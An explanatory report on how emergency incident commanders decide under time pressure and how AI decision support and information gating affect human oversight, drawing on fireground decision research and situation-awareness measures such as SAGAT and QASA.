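# Human oversight of AI decision support in emergency incident command, and how information is filtered for commanders and crews

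## Incident command and the decision support it now uses

Incident command is the way fire, ambulance and police services organise themselves at an emergency. One person, the incident commander, has overall responsibility for tactics, resources and safety, and everyone working at the scene answers to the commander through a short chain of supervisors. At a kitchen fire, the commander may be the officer who arrived on the first engine, with a handful of firefighters and a radio. At a flood, or at an incident with more casualties than the first crews can treat, the commander may direct several hundred people from a dozen agencies.

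Commanders have long assessed a scene by looking at it and listening to the radio. Software now also plots crews on a map, transcribes radio traffic, forecasts where a fire will go, and ranks or drops messages before anyone reads them. A commander who relies on this software needs some way to tell when it is wrong, and usually has only minutes to do so.

### The command structure

American emergency services use the Incident Command System (ICS), which grew out of the California wildfires of 1970, when agencies fighting the same fires had no common terms, radio arrangements or plans. ICS is now part of the National Incident Management System (NIMS), the federal framework for handling emergencies. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) divides NIMS into three components: resource management, command and coordination, and communications and information management. ICS belongs to command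 and coordination, though much of what follows concerns communications and information management.

The first qualified officer to arrive takes command and keeps it until a more senior one takes over after a briefing. At first the commander handles every function personally, then delegates as the incident grows. A large incident has section chiefs for operations, planning, logistics, and finance and administration, plus a safety officer, a public information officer and a liaison officer for other agencies. The safety officer can stop a dangerous action without asking first. Crews work under operations in divisions, which each cover an area such as one floor of a building, and groups, which each do a job such as searching for people and can move between areas to do it.

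The reason for this subdividing is span of control, the number of people or resources that one supervisor can manage effectively. The guide *14 Management Characteristics of NIMS* puts the optimum at five subordinates to one supervisor, but allows that some work, particularly outside operations, needs very different ratios. At that optimum, twelve crews need at least three supervisors between them and the commander. ICS was filtering information through these supervisors long before there was software for it. Each added layer protects the commander's attention, but a supervisor who listens to four crew leaders and radios one sentence to the command post also decides what the commander will not hear.

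The planning section collects and displays information. Its situation unit gathers reports, sends out observers and maintains the maps and status displays; its resources unit tracks where crews are; and its documentation unit keeps the record. Together they produce the situational picture, a shared map, log or summary that many services call a common operating picture. At an ordinary building fire, one aide with a whiteboard or tablet does all of this work. Under the same guide, commanders of small incidents may give the plan orally unless hazardous materials are involved.

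The dispatch centre is outside this chain. Its staff answer emergency calls, send the units, log the times and stay in radio contact with the scene. They often know things that nobody on the scene knows, because trapped residents call the emergency number rather than the command post.

British fire services use nearly the same structure under other names. The incident commander divides the scene into sectors, each with a sector commander, and can appoint an operations commander when there are too many sectors to supervise directly. A command support team keeps the log and stays in contact with the control room (the dispatch centre). When several services respond to a major incident, each has strategic, tactical and operational commanders, whom many people still call gold, silver and bronze.

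### An invented apartment fire

The following fire is an invention. Its numbers come from no incident record and serve only to give the problem a size.

A fire starts at night on the third floor of a six-storey apartment building, and twelve crews attend. In Division 3, three crews attack the fire and a fourth stands by to rescue firefighters in trouble. Four more crews, in Division 4, try to keep the fire out of the floor above. The last four form an evacuation group that searches the upper floors and brings residents down. The commander directly supervises five people: the two division supervisors, the evacuation group supervisor, a safety officer, and a planning chief who watches the software.

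Five sources feed that software, and together they produce 400 data items an hour:

| Source | What it reports | Items an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal drone | Surface temperatures on the outside walls | 50 |
| Building sensors | Smoke, heat, doors, lifts | 90 |
| Body-worn sensors | Each firefighter's air supply, heart rate and movement | 140 |
| Radio transcripts | Speech between crews and supervisors, as text | 90 |
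| Emergency calls | Dispatchers' notes of what residents tell them | 30 |

That is one item every nine seconds. A commander who read each one for five seconds would be reading for more than half of every hour.

Most of the items are routine, such as a full air cylinder or a cold window. A few are urgent, but for different people. Suppose that within one minute the drone records a sharp rise in temperature at a fourth-floor window, a woman on the fifth floor tells a dispatcher that she cannot reach the stairs, and a firefighter in Division 4 runs low on air. The Division 4 supervisor needs to know about the temperature rise at once, the evacuation group needs to know about the woman, and the firefighter's own crew leader needs the air warning before anyone else. The commander probably needs brief reports of the first two, and needs the air warning only if the crew fails to come out.

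### Decision support, information gating and oversight

*Automation* (2003), a human factors standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines automation as a device or system independently doing something that a person formerly did. Automated decision support is a narrower category, covering software that collects, interprets or ranks information, or suggests actions, while a person makes the decision. A program that marks the hot window on the commander's map fits this definition. So does one that recommends pulling Division 4 back, if a person must still give the order.

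Information gating is the set of rules, software or people that determines what information reaches each role, when and in what form. Sorting the three urgent items above is gating, whether a planning chief does it by radio or a program does it by rule. Gating matters most to front-line users, meaning the firefighters, medics, police officers and crew leaders who receive information while crawling, climbing or carrying someone.

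Human oversight means a person's practical ability to notice that a system is wrong and change the outcome in time. Each part can fail separately. A commander may have full authority to overrule the software but not know that its summary left out the fourth-floor window. Another may notice the omission two minutes too late. A third may accept the display without checking it, a habit researchers call automation bias.

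### Four stages of automation

"Automation" covers very different kinds of help, and the usual way to separate them comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They start from the point that automation changes what people do and does not simply take work off them. They then divide the work a machine can take over into four functions, or stages. The hot window can illustrate all of them.

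1. *Gathering information.* The drone flies its own circuit of the building and records the temperature at the window.
2. *Interpreting it.* Software compares the reading with earlier ones and with the smoke detectors inside, and estimates that the fire will take hold on the fourth floor within ten minutes.
3. *Choosing an action.* The software recommends that Division 4 withdraw to the stairwell.
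4. *Carrying it out.* The system sends the withdrawal signal to the crews' radios itself.

According to Parasuraman and colleagues, each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and a designer can set the level for each one separately. The drone may fly without a pilot, for example, while a human alone decides on withdrawal. The model's primary criteria for choosing these levels are the effects on people's mental workload, situation awareness (what they perceive, understand and expect next), complacency and skill decay. Its secondary criteria are reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

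The stages refine an older ten-level scale by Sheridan and Verplank. Some critics think both are misleading because they treat every gain in automation as a loss of human control. The drone is an example of what the critics mean, since it gathers far more information than a firefighter with a hand-held camera could, yet it doesn't reduce the commander's control of the incident and may even increase it. The stages are still useful for specifying what a product does, because product labels are often vague about this.

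Gating is hard to place in the scheme. Ranking messages looks like interpretation, stage two, but a program that sends the window reading to Division 4 and withholds it from the evacuation group has chosen an action and carried it out without human involvement. A product that only gives advice about tactics can therefore still fully automate who receives which information.

### What is on sale

Jensen, Riposo and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, tried to count the AI products that could support American emergency management, from preparedness to recovery (*AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, 2026). They listed 45 areas of work, then searched for products between October 2025 and March 2026 using the web, company databases, conference exhibitor lists, expert tips and repeated queries to large language models. They found 1,892 candidates and narrowed these to 1,179 products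 from 717 companies.

Companies designed only 25% of the products in that total for emergency work. Another 24% have a documented use in it, and 48% are general tools with no emergency design, such as ChatGPT and customer-service software. The researchers could not classify the remaining 3%. The purpose-built share rises to 35% among products for the response phase and to 73% in fire management and suppression, but the fire category has just 45 products, so only about 33 are purpose-built. Single-hazard products also serve wildfire best, so the commander of an apartment fire probably has fewer still.

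Products are concentrated on the commander's information problem. Jensen and colleagues associate 516 with situational awareness, hazard monitoring and information sharing, and 340 with incident coordination and decision support, with many in both groups. Another 96 help with taking calls and dispatching, mostly by transcribing, translating and summarising for the call-taker, and 44 deal with hazardous environments and responders' own health, including body-worn monitors. The apartment fire is fictional, but its equipment is not unusual. Products that combine feeds are scarcer. Most situational awareness products supply one kind of feed, such as weather or satellite images, so staff have to assemble the overall picture themselves.

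Products on the market mostly cover the early stages of the four. For public warnings and evacuations, Jensen and colleagues found that AI detected hazards, modelled their spread and drafted messages, while people or fixed rules still issued the orders. Newer assistants go further, writing situation reports and answering questions in plain language. They are built into the software of emergency operations centres, the off-site rooms that coordinate large incidents. Fire management products go furthest, from detection through spread prediction and suppression planning to aircraft that fight fires autonomously, which is stage four.

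It is harder to say how many commanders use these products. Nearly three-quarters have a documented deployment at several sites or worldwide, but that figure includes general cloud platforms whose customers may not work in emergencies, and Jensen and colleagues did not observe products in use or measure how well they work. The best adoption data they cite come from a 2025 Argonne National Laboratory survey of emergency management offices, in which AI was the least accessible of eight technologies. Among rural, suburban, county and small-population offices, 39% said they could not get it, and offices serving more than 500,000 residents were over twice as likely to have access as those serving fewer than 50,000. These offices coordinate planning and recovery and seldom run a fireground, so their answers are only a rough guide to which tools incident commanders have.

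Some of the obstacles would arise at the scene, where fires and floods damage networks and concrete stairwells block signals even when the network is working. About 78% of the products stop working without a continuous online connection, 11% tolerate short interruptions, and 10% can run fully offline. In addition, 62% of the products need technical work to connect them to a buyer's existing systems, and 68% of the companies do not publicly advertise round-the-clock technical help.

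Independent assurance is almost absent. Companies claim to follow either of the two main AI governance standards for fewer than 1% of the products. Outside auditors can certify compliance with the international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is voluntary and has no certification, so a buyer cannot check a claim to follow it. By contrast, about 60% of the companies publish some evidence of managing cybersecurity risk. Jensen and colleagues point out that a missing claim does not prove bad practice. Their figures are also somewhat uncertain, because language models extracted most of the product details from public material, much of it published by the companies themselves. Seven analysts reviewed a random sample of 240 products and found the classifications plausible, but this review did not test whether the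 companies' statements were true.

Wider certification would give fire chiefs limited assurance about how well the software performs. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI, so a company could hold the certificate even if its software missed one hot window in five. A fire service that wants to know the miss rate has to get test results from the vendor or run its own trial.

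## How incident commanders decide under time pressure

In classical decision theory, the decision maker lists the options, scores each one on everything that matters, such as safety, speed and cost, and chooses the one with the best total. Fire services have taught a simpler sequence with much the same logic, in which the commander assesses the situation, forms a plan and carries it out. In 1985 the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues asked American fire officers how they had made decisions at difficult incidents. Most of the time, the officers had considered only one option, although the researchers had expected them to narrow the comparison to two.

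### Recognition-primed decision making

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, named this process recognition-primed decision making. In one of their cases, a commander answered a call to a suspected basement fire in an apartment building and saw no smoke from the front. In the basement he found flames filling the laundry chute and spreading past the ceiling. He recognized the type of fire, one that climbs a vertical shaft, so he expected it to keep rising, judged that his crew could still contain it, and knew that the usual response is to attack from above. He sent a hose to the second floor and never considered evacuating the building.

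He could also check his expectation against what he saw. The fire had passed the third floor, and when he inspected the building again, smoke was coming from the eaves at the front, which would not happen if the fire were confined to the chute. He pictured how the flames must have hit the fourth-floor ceiling and spread along the hall, and he now saw a different type of incident, in which rescue came first. He called for more crews to search the fourth floor and keep the front stairs clear.

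A commander who has a moment to spare, or has doubts about an action, imagines carrying it out before ordering it. Klein and colleagues describe a rescue officer at a wrecked car with jammed doors and an unconscious driver. The standard tool was a hydraulic cutter, but he noticed that the roof supports had already snapped. He imagined pushing the roof off and lifting the driver out, including the angle of the lift and how to support the man's back. He went through it at least twice, found no problem, and gave the order.

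If the imagined action fails, the commander adjusts it or moves to the next one. Another officer had to secure a woman dangling from a sign support on a highway overpass. In under a minute, he rejected a standard harness, then a standard strap, then an improvised use of the strap, and settled on a firefighter's ladder belt, without comparing any two options side by side. The belt was too big for her, and she slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. Recognition had quickly given him a workable option, but he realised only afterwards that a simple rope would have been better.

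The evidence for the model came from interviews in which 26 officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, described 32 incidents. Each officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then built a timeline and asked what he had seen and known at each point, and what else he could have done. The interviews produced 156 decision points. At 127 of them (81%), the officer recognised a familiar type of situation and acted on it. At 18 (12%), he compared options, usually on one overriding concern such as safety, and at the other 11 he had to invent a response. About 78% of the decisions took less than a minute, not counting the time spent working out what was going on.

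The 81% partly reflects how the researchers counted. They recorded a decision point wherever an alternative existed, even when the officer had not thought of one and the interviewer had to suggest something only a novice would try. Counting these moments raises the share of decisions attributed to recognition. The researchers also relied on the officers' memories and did not formally check whether different coders would agree. But they had chosen difficult incidents, where deliberation should have been more common. Klein and colleagues offered the model as a source of hypotheses and did not claim to have proved it.

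### What commanders do at real incidents

Thirty years later, head-mounted cameras let researchers rely less on memory. Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015), in *An investigation of operational decision making in situ*, filmed 23 commanders from six UK fire services at 33 incidents, including house fires, road crashes and storm damage. Two researchers, both experienced fire officers, coded the footage as situation assessment, plan formulation or plan execution. Within 24 hours, the commanders watched their own footage and explained what they had been thinking.

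The researchers then looked at whether planning or action, the only two possibilities, followed each spell of assessment. By chance, each would follow 50% of the time. At each commander's first filmed incident, action came next 78% of the time, and the pattern held across all 33 incidents. An average incident contained about 41 instances of assessment, 17 of action and fewer than six of planning. Planning was just as scarce at the start, when a commander might be expected to do most of it. At 27 of the 33 incidents, the commander's first move after assessment was to act.

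Time pressure does not fully explain why commanders skip explicit planning. Cohen-Hatton and colleagues compared 11 urgent, high-risk incidents, nine high-risk incidents with time to think, and 13 low-risk incidents with no urgency, and found no significant difference between the three groups. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, commanders often skipped explicit planning even when they had time for it.

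These results support the recognition part of Klein's model better than the mental simulation part. Cohen-Hatton and colleagues also coded how far ahead commanders were looking, and seldom found them anticipating how the incident would develop. Commanders may have pictured this silently without the camera capturing it, but they could have mentioned it in the interviews the next day. Neither study assessed whether the decisions were good, so the results describe how experienced commanders decide without showing whether they should decide that way.

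Commanders also describe themselves as more deliberate than they look on film. Bearman, Hayes and colleagues (2025) surveyed 154 Australian emergency personnel and interviewed 36 for *The current state and future needs of decision making*. In the survey, 69% said they mostly or always knew the right decision on arrival, but 79% said they mostly or always weighed up options before deciding. The sample covered more than fireground command, and interviewees said structured analysis was more common in incident management teams than at the scene. The survey also asked about general habits, whereas Klein's interviewers had asked about particular moments, and a general question may prompt people to describe how they think they ought to decide.

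### The decision control process

Acting without an explicit plan has a cost even when the action is right, because the crews and other services can't share a plan that nobody has stated. Sometimes the action is also wrong. Cohen-Hatton and Honey, in *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes in Virtual and Simulated Fire and Rescue*, give the example of a commander who learns that people are trapped and is about to send crews straight in. The smoke, however, suggests an imminent backdraft, the violent ignition that occurs when air reaches a fire starved of oxygen. Their remedy is a set of three "decision controls", which are questions for a commander who has an action in mind but has not yet ordered it:

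- Why am I doing this?
- What do I expect to happen?
- Are the benefits worth the risks?

The commander only has to check the option they reached through recognition, not think of a second one. In the trapped-person example, asking what will happen when the crew opens the door gives the commander a reason to think about the smoke again.

Cohen-Hatton and Honey tested the questions in three experiments. In the first, 48 commanders received about an hour of training, either standard or with the decision controls added. Within an hour of finishing, they commanded a house fire, a road collision and a burning skip in virtual reality. The researchers then repeated the scenarios on a training ground and staged the house fire as a live burn. In all three experiments, commanders with standard training tended to go straight from gathering information to acting. Those who had learned the questions were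 more likely to form explicit plans and to anticipate what would happen next. Testing people within an hour of training cannot show how long the habit lasts, and more explicit plans are not always better.

The decision control process in UK guidance came from this research. In that process, commanders make the checks after choosing an action and before ordering it, however they arrived at the choice. Cardiff University's *Improving decision making in the emergency services* credits the work with changing national guidance, policy and training. The university is describing its own research, but the research is closely linked to the guidance, since The Hippocratic Post, a medical news site, names Cohen-Hatton as a co-author of the national guidance on incident command.

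When several services respond together, British commanders also use the Joint Decision Model. Butler, Flin and colleagues (2024) set out its steps in *Emergency management decision-making in a changing world*: gather information, assess the risks and set a strategy, review legal powers and guidance, identify options and contingency plans, then act and review the result. This model is much closer to the classical comparison of options.

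Neither procedure guarantees an unbiased check. Butler and colleagues cite research in which stressful simulated incidents biased which information fire commanders accepted. A commander could answer all three questions from that biased selection. One of the Australian interviewees told Bearman and colleagues that some commanders use analysis "to support their own bad idea".

### When to trust a commander's intuition

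Klein spent much of his career documenting expert skill, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was best known for documenting errors in intuitive judgement. In 2009 they published a joint paper on when to trust intuition, which Krasuski (2015) summarises in *Conditions for Normative Decision Making at the Fire Ground*. They agreed that an intuitive judgement may come from real skill or from a misapplied rule of thumb. Real skill requires an environment regular enough for the same cues to point reliably to the same outcomes, and enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those regularities.

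A routine house fire meets both conditions fairly well. Houses have similar layouts, fires in them develop in similar ways, and the officers in Klein's study had attended hundreds. Officers also get fast feedback on some actions. One officer at a factory fire knew that if his hoses were reaching the seat of the fire, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. When it didn't, he concluded that the fire was deeper inside.

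Feedback on riskier decisions is worse. A commander who sends a crew into a burning house and gets everyone out may never learn how close the floor came to collapsing. One officer in Klein's study did find out. He was inside a house, spraying what looked like the seat of the fire, when he noticed that the water was having little effect and that the house was very hot and strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed within a minute. The seat of the fire was in the basement. He called it a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he had noticed that the scene did not fit the pattern of an ordinary house fire.

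Krasuski doubts that commanders get enough practice even with common fires. He says skilled intuition takes tens of thousands of hours with high-quality feedback, but the most experienced commander in Warsaw had 1,256 hours in command, or about 31 forty-hour weeks, with feedback of middling quality. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because officers learn to read smoke, heat and floors as firefighters, before they take command. It is more persuasive for skills that only commanders practise, such as moving crews around a large incident. Newer commanders in the UK could also expect less practice, because the number of incidents there was falling when Cohen-Hatton and colleagues wrote.

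Battery and chemical fires are harder to judge. They follow physical laws as strictly as furniture fires do, but the visible cues may reveal little about what is happening inside a battery pack or a tank, and few commanders have seen enough of these fires to learn the cues that exist. An oil pumping station fire in Klein's study shows that inexperience alone can leave commanders unable to choose a course of action. A storage tank had ruptured and ignited, and the chiefs of six small-town fire companies had never dealt with anything like it. They spent two days trying to work out what to do and took the third off to plan. Eventually they brought in consultants, who had learned from fighting fires on that scale and saw at once what was needed.

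Those chiefs knew they were out of their depth, but a rare fire is more dangerous when it looks ordinary. Kern, Hüttenbrenner and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Making in Emergency Response Organisations*, discuss the 2013 fire at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas. The cues suggested a building fire, so the crews began a conventional attack. Ammonium nitrate stored at the site then detonated, killing several firefighters. Kern and colleagues first state that someone had told the crews about the large quantities of ammonium nitrate, but later that this information was not readily available.

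A commander in that position needs to stop and analyse, but might not. Bearman and colleagues review a study of Baltic sea rescue in which people favoured analysis when the obvious cues were misleading or the goals conflicted, but drifted back towards intuition when complexity became very high. Commanders may therefore fall back on intuition in the most confusing incidents, where they have had little chance to develop it.

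### Improving the picture or computing the decision

Klein and colleagues hold the naturalistic view, one of two main views about what software should do for commanders. It is based on how experts work in practice. On this view, commanders under time pressure have no time to compare options, so they recognise the type of situation and act on that. Software should therefore help them read the situation correctly, after which a suitable action will usually come to mind. In 1988, Klein and colleagues predicted that commanders would ignore software that offered options, or would perform worse with it. Testing this hypothesis requires experiments that compare software that displays the situation with software that recommends actions.

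The strongest objection to the naturalistic view is that how commanders decide is weak evidence for how they should be helped. The chiefs at the pumping station could see the burning tank but did not know how to fight it, so a clearer picture would have done little for them. Nor would it have helped the officer on the overpass, who needed someone to suggest using a rope. Both lacked an option, and under the naturalistic view software would not suggest options.

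Krasuski takes the normative view, which starts from how a rational decision maker should choose. He argues that sensors have narrowed the gap between what people and machines can perceive at a fire, that research on biases gives reason to doubt human judgement, and that computers calculate faster and more accurately. He describes a project called ICRA that combined building plans, gas and temperature readings, the locations of residents and firefighters, body sensors, hose pressures and records of past incidents. He proposes feeding such data into fire and evacuation models to fill in a decision matrix. Each row is a way the incident might develop, each column is an available decision, and each cell is the outcome of that decision if the incident develops that way.

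The fourth-floor window in the invented apartment fire can illustrate this. Suppose the commander must decide whether Division 4, the four crews on that floor, should stay or withdraw, and someone has scored how bad each outcome would be. These scores are also invented:

| What the fire does | Division 4 stays | Division 4 withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks through to the fourth floor | 100 | 20 |
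| Stays below | 0 | 10 |

A standard rule is to choose the decision with the lowest expected loss, which is the sum of the scores in its column, each multiplied by the probability of its row. If the chance of a breakthrough is 20%, staying has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20. Withdrawing has an expected loss of 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 10 = 12, so the crews should withdraw. The two decisions are equally good when the chance is one in nine, about 11%.

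The best objection to computed decisions is that crews would stay at a forecast of 10% and leave at 12%, and no fire model is likely to be that precise about a real building. The threshold depends just as much on the scores. Someone has to decide how much worse it is to lose a crew than a floor, and doubling the score for losing a crew from 100 to 200 lowers the threshold to about 5%. Probabilities based on past incidents will also be least reliable for rare fires, where commanders most need help. Krasuski's paper proposes a framework and reports no trial in which the framework outperformed a commander.

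Krasuski concedes that people still mostly read the fireground better than machines do. His case is strongest for what he calls budgeting, such as calculating how much water and how many crews a plan needs and how long they will take to deploy. Few supporters of the naturalistic view would object to getting quick answers to those questions. Either side could also use the matrix, since ICRA used it to present information to the commander. But Krasuski goes much further when he suggests that this research might eventually remove the human from the decision.

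Current tools often fall short on either view of how commanders decide. Kern and colleagues, whose EMERDEC project studies the first phase of emergency response, argue that many digital systems supply large amounts of raw data without helping the commander interpret it, which may add to the mental load. They also think so few tactical commanders use these systems partly because many designers assume that commanders follow the formal cycle of listing and comparing options. Their argument draws mainly on earlier research and accident cases, but EMERDEC's simulations, which record commanders' heart rate and gaze, should provide more direct evidence.

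Respondents to the Australian survey named 183 decision tools that their organisations provided, about 87% of which were procedures, guidelines or checklists. Most respondents (69%) found the tools clear and easy to use, but 31% said the tools did not apply in most situations, 29% said they took too long, and 23% had trouble getting them when needed. Because most of the tools were procedures, guidelines or checklists, these complaints are little evidence about AI. A third of respondents regularly used tools or procedures that their organisation had not approved, most often because these suited the situation better.

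## Situation awareness: what it means and how it is measured

Klein and colleagues wanted software to help commanders read a situation correctly. A fire service testing such software needs to know whether its commanders have done so, preferably before the outcome of the fire is known. Researchers call a commander's understanding of an incident "situation awareness".

### Perception, comprehension and projection

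The human factors researcher Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels. Wolbers (2024), in *Unified command?*, quotes her 1995 definition. At the invented apartment fire, the levels might look like this:

1. *Perception.* The commander notices on the drone feed that a fourth-floor window has become much hotter.
2. *Comprehension.* The commander concludes that the fire has probably broken through the third-floor ceiling.
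3. *Projection.* The commander expects smoke to reach the fourth-floor landing within minutes, while the evacuation group is still bringing residents down past it.

A commander can fail at any level of situation awareness. One misses the reading, another sees it but attributes it to flames from the window below, and a third understands it but forgets who is on the stairs. Commanders also don't always go through the levels in order. The officer in Klein's study who ordered everyone out just before the floor collapsed expected trouble without knowing where the fire was.

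### Individual, team and distributed awareness

Researchers disagree about where situation awareness is located. Edgar, Catherwood and colleagues (2018) describe three positions in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness (QASA)*. Some researchers place it in one person's head, some place it in displays and other sources of information, and others think it arises from people interacting with their surroundings.

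The third position leads to the idea of distributed awareness, in which each person knows a different part of the situation. At the apartment fire, the Division 4 supervisor knows about the hot window and the evacuation group knows about the woman on the fifth floor. As Wolbers notes, people with different roles don't always need the same awareness. The two groups can work well with different knowledge until the evacuation group has to bring the woman down past the fourth floor. It then needs to know what Division 4 knows. Team awareness concerns this shared knowledge, which changes from moment to moment as people talk.

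Critics of distributed awareness object that it credits objects with thinking. In a related account, situated awareness, a person keeps some information in mind and knows where to find the rest, which avoids this objection. The difference matters for oversight because a warning on a screen in the command vehicle is part of the system's information, but it cannot help a commander who neither reads it nor knows to look for it. Most measures test what individuals know, though researchers can use them on people working together.

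### Actual and perceived awareness

On 6 July 1994, a wildfire on Storm King Mountain in Colorado overran firefighters trying to escape uphill. Twelve of them died, including the team leader, and two others died elsewhere on the mountain. Edgar, Catherwood and colleagues (2012), in *I always know what's going on*, point out that the man in charge could have asked for a weather report at any time, and that it would have warned him of the weather change that drove the fire over the crews. They conclude that his awareness was poor and that he did not know it.

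Actual situation awareness is how well a person's beliefs match the facts, and perceived awareness is how good the person thinks that match is. Commanders who know they are missing something can ask for it or choose a safer plan, but those who wrongly feel well informed have no reason to do either.

One objection to the concept of situation awareness, which applies to this account of Storm King Mountain, is that it explains errors only after the fact. The evidence for the leader's poor awareness is that he did not get the report and people died, but his poor awareness is also the explanation for why he did not get the report. Saying that a commander "lost situation awareness" may therefore only rename the mistake. Once an investigator knows the outcome, they can nearly always find some fact that would have changed it had the commander known it.

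The best reply to this objection is to ask everyone the same questions about their awareness during the task or immediately afterwards. Researchers can then find that a commander who made a mistake had good awareness, which is impossible if the mistake itself is the evidence of poor awareness. This answers only part of the objection, because awareness can explain errors only if low scores also accompany bad decisions. Edgar and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have had difficulty linking awareness to performance, and suggest that confidence may be one reason, since people act on what they think they know.

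### Stopping the task to ask questions

Endsley's measure is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The researcher freezes a simulation, asks the participant about the situation, and checks the answers against what was happening in the simulation. The questions can cover all three levels of situation awareness. A fire commander, for example, might be asked where each crew is, what the smoke indicates, and which floor the fire will reach next.

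Freezing the task may affect the performance the researcher wants to study. Endsley reported that brief freezes made no significant difference, but McGowan and Banbury found that interruptions made people do worse on a test of spotting driving hazards. Researchers can use a related method that asks the questions without stopping the task, or they can ask afterwards, although this also tests memory. Questions during the task can also give hints, because a commander who has just answered one about the stairs will probably watch the stairs. Researchers can add decoy questions to reduce this effect.

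SAGAT requires pausing the task, which is impossible at a real fire, so it is better suited to simulators. A percentage of correct answers also doesn't show whether a commander is missing real dangers or believing in false ones, a difference that matters to a fire service.

### True or false: the QASA method

Researchers at the University of Gloucestershire developed Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness (QASA) to separate the two kinds of error. Participants read statements about an incident, about half of them false, and mark each one true or false. They also rate their confidence in each answer, usually from "guess" to "certain", which measures their perceived awareness.

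The scoring uses signal detection theory, which describes how people or instruments tell signals from noise. Here, a true statement is the signal. Accepting it is a hit and rejecting it is a miss. Accepting a false statement is a false alarm and rejecting it is a correct rejection. Two rates summarise all the answers:

- Hit rate: H = hits / (hits + misses)
- False-alarm rate: F = false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections)

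The theory assumes that each statement feels more or less convincing, and that true ones usually feel more convincing than false ones. Sensitivity is how far apart the two sets are. The criterion is how convincing a statement must feel before the person accepts it. If the two sets follow bell curves of equal width, the standard formulas are:

- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

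The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means the person is guessing. The value of c is positive when the person demands a lot of evidence (a conservative criterion) and negative when they accept statements easily (a liberal one).

Suppose two commanders each judge 12 true and 12 false statements about the apartment fire. For commander A, z(H) is 0.43 and z(F) is −1.38, so d′ = 0.43 + 1.38 = 1.81 and c = −½ (0.43 − 1.38) = 0.48.

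| | Commander A | Commander B |
|---|---|---|
| True statements accepted | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| False statements accepted | 1 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Hit rate, H | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| False-alarm rate, F | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| Criterion, c | +0.48 | −0.48 |

Both commanders got 19 of the 24 answers right and were equally good at telling true statements from false ones. But A rejected four true statements, which might have included a report that the woman on the fifth floor could not reach the stairs. B rejected only one true statement but believed four false ones, and might send a crew to search an empty flat. A fire service has to make a similar choice between these two kinds of error when it sets the threshold for an automatic alarm.

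Edgar and colleagues use different formulas in QASA, partly because d′ behaves badly with few statements and has no finite value when someone accepts every true statement or rejects every false one. When H is larger than F, their formulas are:

- Awareness: A′ = 0.5 + [(H − F)² + (H − F)] / [4H(1 − F)]
- Bias: B″ = [H(1 − H) − F(1 − F)] / [H(1 − H) + F(1 − F)]

QASA rescales both to run from −100 to +100. Commanders A and B would each score 76 for awareness, with bias scores of +49 and −49 before a final logarithmic adjustment. Positive bias is conservative and negative bias is liberal. Bias here means a general readiness to accept or reject information, whatever its source, so it differs from automation bias. It also differs slightly from the criterion, because it can change when statements become more or less convincing even if the person's threshold stays the same.

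The score depends heavily on the choice of statements. For a simulated factory fire, a senior officer wrote 42 statements, such as "The factory had an asbestos roof", and two firefighters rated their importance. After 35 firefighters had taken the test, Edgar and colleagues dropped 11 statements that were badly worded, unimportant or that the raters disagreed on. Answers to the original 42 had almost no internal consistency, so a firefighter who got one right was hardly more likely to get the others right. Low consistency may be acceptable, because someone can know about the roof and not about the water supply, but it makes a single awareness score harder to interpret.

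Edgar and colleagues also tested whether the score falls when awareness is actually lost. They had 64 volunteers learn from feedback which abstract images belonged to a category, then changed the category halfway through without telling them. The 45 who had learned the first category well enough then showed a sharp fall in awareness scores, and their confidence fell slightly later. This is a good answer to the charge of circularity because the researchers caused the loss and knew when it happened.

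Participants who ended with a liberal bias (a tendency to accept information) mostly recovered, unlike those who ended with a conservative bias (a tendency to reject it). Rejecting too much information may have kept the conservative group from learning the new rule. However, the researchers chose the groups after looking at the data, and the difference in final awareness was not significant in a second experiment with street photographs.

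### Conservative and liberal firefighters

Catherwood, Edgar and colleagues (2012), in *Fire alarm or false alarm?!*, used QASA with 50 fire service personnel in a tabletop exercise and 16 in a breathing-apparatus exercise. In both exercises, they found a conservative group and a liberal group with similar awareness. Sallis's doctoral thesis (2015), *How does bias / scope influence the operational outcome*, describes the exercises in more detail.

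In the tabletop exercise, crews watched slides and video of the drive to a house fire and the rooms inside, then judged 20 statements. Twenty-nine crew members had a liberal bias, 15 had a conservative bias and six had none. Their average awareness score was 71, compared with 57 for 30 students, so the scores reflected some professional knowledge. The crews' bias did not differ significantly from the students', and neither awareness nor bias was related to years of experience.

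In the breathing-apparatus exercise, teams of two or three searched a dark, smoke-filled training building along a guideline, then judged 19 statements. Nine people were conservative in their judgements and seven were liberal. All 16 had walked past a gas cylinder outside the building, but only four said it had been there. Several reasoned that they would not have gone in if they had seen a cylinder by the door, so it could not have been there.

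Sallis thinks that a conservative bias, with attention narrowed to the task, could explain the missed cylinder. That can be only part of the explanation, because twelve people missed it and at least three of them must have been in the liberal group. The firefighters' own account suggests that they filled a gap in what they had seen with an assumption about how they would have behaved.

The division into two groups is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers sorted people by bias score and the groups were bound to differ in bias. The scores are also unstable because they are based on few statements. With ten true and ten false statements, someone who accepts eight true ones and one false one has a bias of +28 before the logarithmic adjustment. Accepting two more false ones changes it to −14. Edgar and colleagues later gave 20 statements as the absolute minimum, which the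 tabletop exercise only just met and the breathing-apparatus exercise did not. The exercises did show that people with similar awareness made different kinds of error, but researchers would have to test the same people again to learn whether those differences are stable traits of the individual.

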